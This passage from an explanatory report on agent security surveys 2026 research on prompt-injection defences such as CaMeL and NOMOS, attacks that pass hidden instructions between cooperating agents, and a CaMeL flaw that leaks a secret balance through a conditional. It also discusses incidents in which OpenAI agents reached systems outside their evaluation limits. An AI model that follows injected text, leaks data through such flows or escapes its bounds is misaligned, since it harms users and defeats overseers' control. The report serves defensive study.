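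Some of the improvement came from employees, who had to approve a plan or answer a question in 8 of the 25 tasks with the checks on and in none with them off. The study also used only one application, one small and now old model (GPT-4o-mini), and a single attempt at each request. It is good evidence that checks needn't make an agent less useful, but its estimate of how much they help is weak.

### Asking the model to be careful, or limiting what it can do

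Sohail and Haider assumed that the model was unreliable, but not that anyone was trying to trick it. AgentDojo, a widely used set of tests, covers deliberate attacks. It has 97 ordinary tasks involving office work, Slack messages, banking and travel, and hides attackers' instructions in the material that the agent reads.

*NOMOS* (2026) uses part of AgentDojo to compare defences that restrict the model with defences that only ask it to be careful. The NOMOS system turns a company's written policies into checks on each action.

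| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Marking outside text as untrusted | 36.5% | Almost unchanged |
| Repeating the user's request | 31.9% | Almost unchanged |
| Removing tools that the task doesn't seem to need | 11.8% | 58.3% |
| Checking each action against written policies | 0% | 70.8% |

Removing whole tools reduced agents' usefulness more than checking each action did, and it stopped fewer attacks. A tool that looks unnecessary at the start may turn out to be essential, and an attacker can still do harm through a tool the task needs by choosing the recipient.

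### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, stops an agent from basing its plan on anything an outsider could have written. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains the design. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted material but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can apply rules such as never emailing private data to anyone not authorised to see it.

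For the clinic's one-form agent, the program might open the patient's file, have the second model find the diagnosis, and enter it in the form. If the file contained a hidden instruction to email the records to a stranger, it would have no effect, because the program has no step for sending email. But hidden text could make the second model return the wrong diagnosis. CaMeL therefore rules out attacks that add new actions, and relies on its data rules to catch attacks that misuse actions already in the plan.

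Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured CaMeL's two protections, planning first and data rules, separately on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Of 144 combinations of a task and an attack, 97 needed an action that the plan would never contain, so planning first should defeat about two-thirds of the attacks by itself. A few attacks still succeeded with the data rules off, but with them on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished.

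The rules cut the share of banking tasks that CaMeL completed from between 67% and 71%, depending on the model, to 37.5%. Many of the lost tasks were probably impossible under the rules. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill, for example, the amount comes from a file that an outsider may have written, and a strict rule forbids using such data to set a payment.

Garby and colleagues built an alternative in which the plan can explicitly approve a particular piece of untrusted data. It completed 75% of the tasks with GPT-5.2. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a text file said, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking where data came from can't prevent such attacks, because the user did ask the agent to follow the file.

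Other 2026 results also show complete or nearly complete protection, but with far fewer tasks completed or much slower performance. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own, looser defence. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL took an average of 81.7 seconds per task, compared with 6.3 for an undefended agent and 10.3 for ToolFence. These comparisons come from researchers proposing rivals to CaMeL, who may not have set it up as well as its designers would have.

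### Work that nobody can plan in advance

AgentDojo probably makes CaMeL look more practical than it is. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after reading something. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this. For instance, an agent buying something online may find that it first has to log in with a code the shop emails. An undefended GPT-4o agent completed 53% of these tasks. With CaMeL, agents built on GPT-4o and three other models completed none.

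Those were older models, but a newer one would face the same problem if it had to write the whole plan before seeing the website. Other defences also lost much of their usefulness. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that most defences can't handle tasks where the next step depends on what the agent reads.

One solution is to plan for many possibilities. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The agents' plans had about 40 branches each, compared with about four for AgentDojo, and covered events such as a cookie notice. Of 109 tasks that an ordinary Claude agent had completed, the protected version completed 57% in at least one of five attempts, but only 28% on the first attempt, which is closer to what a user would experience.

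More branches also give attackers more opportunities to influence what the agent does. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it while following its plan for closing such notices. The attacker couldn't add a step to the plan but could influence which step the agent took.

### When protected agents work together

A team of agents can be unsafe even when CaMeL protects each one. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested such a team by having a user ask it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie. One agent fetched the records, which contained a hidden instruction, and the orchestrator put the summary into its request to a third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it sent the applicants' details to both Julie and the attacker.

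Each agent had followed its own rules, but the hidden text had changed from untrusted data into a trusted instruction as it passed between them. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents pass instructions and data separately. On a version of AgentDojo for teams, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with the fix. Protecting each agent individually stopped nearly all the attacks in the test, but an attacker who knew about the weakness could target it.

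### Which businesses can lock an agent down

Strict limits cost least in jobs that need few kinds of action. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues recommended a locked-down scope for straightforward, high-volume work that needs more flexibility than ordinary software. They give three examples:

- customer service agents that give standard answers or help people choose a product
- agents that check claims and other documents, or turn them into structured data
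- agents that handle support requests, refund disputes and account changes from the public.

In all of these, the agent may be dealing with strangers or their agents, so the company can't assume the other side is honest. Reid and colleagues advise giving the company's agents only actions that can't cause serious harm, even in combination. They also recommend standard procedures, fixed formats for passing work between agents, and tests in which a person plays the part of the model and tries to break out. They accept that the result is far less versatile than a general assistant.

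The clinic's insurance forms fit the second example well. Refund disputes are harder because the agent has to respond to whatever the customer writes. A company could let the agent refund small amounts and send larger ones to a person, which limits the loss from each mistake without requiring a complete plan.

### Three different threats

Whether a limit works depends on what it has to stop. An agent might make a mistake, such as entering the wrong diagnosis code. An outsider might manipulate it through text in a patient's file. Or the agent might try to get around its limits, for example when a rule stops it from finishing a task.

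| Limit | Honest error | Manipulation by outsiders | An agent working against its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short runs | Leave less time for errors to build up | Help little if the theft takes seconds | Hinder long plans if the runs are really separate |
| Small task | Gives fewer chances to go wrong | Helps little if it exists only in the instructions | Helps little if it exists only in the instructions |
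| Permissions | Block forbidden actions, but not mistakes in allowed ones | Work well if the plan and data rules are strict | Work if the software is sound and the allowed actions are harmless |
| Narrow knowledge | May cause more errors in unusual cases | Doesn't stop the agent from being fooled | Removes skills needed for escape, if the job doesn't need them |

Most of the evidence on permissions concerns the first two threats. CaMeL protects its planning model from outsiders, but relies on that model to write a plan that serves the user. If the planning model were working against the clinic, only the data rules would restrict it.

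Garby and colleagues proved that even a plan from a completely compromised model must obey their rules, as long as the plan doesn't approve any untrusted data. The proof assumes that developers have labelled all the data correctly and put a check on every sensitive action. *Bounded Agents* (2026) also describes tests of enforcing limits from outside a compromised model. That system lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by 8.6 percentage points, even with a simulated person approving some of the blocked actions.

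Software without such a proof may contain unnoticed flaws. Garby and colleagues found some in CaMeL. Suppose a program starts with a note that reads "rich", changes it to "poor" if a secret account balance is low, and sends an email only if the note still reads "rich". When the balance is high, the note is never changed, so CaMeL treats it as public and allows the email. The recipient can then infer that the balance is not low. An agent would be unlikely to write this program by accident, but one trying to leak information might.

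### Agents that went outside their limits

The third threat has occurred in practice. In 2026, agents at OpenAI given bounded evaluation tasks reached systems outside their limits. Observers disagree about the main lesson.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, attribute these incidents mainly to poor security. They argue that OpenAI hadn't taken adequate precautions, and that known methods would have prevented the most prominent incident. They think controlling more capable agents will still take new research, better tools and changes in how companies are run. They expect companies to achieve more by spending extra money on controlling agents than on aligning them, which means training them to have the right aims. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

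Many AI safety researchers instead see a failure of alignment. As Kapoor and Narayanan describe this view, alignment will get harder as agents learn to reason covertly, and more capable agents will cause more frequent and more damaging incidents. Better security would then help for a while, but developers would still depend on it to contain agents that are trying to escape.

Both readings can be right, because one explains why the agents succeeded and the other explains why they tried. The disagreement is mostly about what will happen next. Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up with capability if companies and governments invest enough. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. Both mistakes are reasons to be less optimistic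 about limits that depend on careful companies and flawless software.

*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, with Nobel Suhendra, 2026) argues that the incidents show the limits of AI's generality rather than a rebellion, because these models can't reassess whether a plan still makes sense. The distinction matters for how people understand AI but makes little difference to the clinic, since an agent that thoughtlessly pursues its task past a limit can do as much damage as one that crosses it deliberately.

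OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), its frontier training now runs with no live internet access. Removing a connection is simpler than checking everything that passes through it, and leaves fewer places for mistakes. Removing the connection works for training, where a stored copy of the internet may be enough, but an agent that submits forms to insurers needs a connection to them.

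### Whether the protection weakens as models improve

Against honest errors and outsiders, permission limits should work at least as well with a more capable model, and cost less. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL, without data rules, on a set of professional tasks for teams of agents. It lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Strong models can also be harder to fool in the first place. With no defence, attacks on the team version of AgentDojo succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. (Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that more determined attackers have beaten every leading model tested.)

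The outlook is worse if the agent itself works against its limits, because a more capable agent is better at finding flaws. As a simple model, suppose the software has *n* flaws that would let an agent out, and the agent has a chance *q* of finding each one. The chance that the limit holds is

(1 − *q*)^*n*.

In a hypothetical case where the software enforcing a limit has 20 flaws and an agent has a 1% chance of finding each, the limit holds about 82% of the time. If a better model has a 10% chance of finding each flaw, the same software holds only 12% of the time, and developers would have to remove 18 of the 20 flaws to get back to 81%. A limit that was safe with last year's model therefore needs testing again with this year's. Proofs like Garby and colleagues' are valuable because they rule out whole classes of flaws, however good the agent is at searching.

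A more capable agent can also do more harm with the actions it is allowed, even without a software flaw to exploit. Letting an agent write to insurers is fairly safe if it writes clumsily, but less safe if it is an expert at persuading people to approve false claims.

Narrow knowledge would avoid much of this problem, since a model with no knowledge of computer security is unlikely to find the flaws. It could still make mistakes or treat a forged document as genuine, so the clinic would need permission limits as well. But a strict system like CaMeL needs a good planner. When Foerster and colleagues changed the model that read the screen, the share of tasks completed within five attempts stayed between 65% and 68%, while changing the planner made a large difference. A developer could therefore use a narrow model to read untrusted material, but would probably still want a general model to write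 the plans for open-ended work.

Routine work such as the clinic's form doesn't need a general planner, because an ordinary program can follow a fixed plan. If a narrow model read the files, no general model would be involved, so improvements in general AI wouldn't weaken the clinic's limits from the inside.
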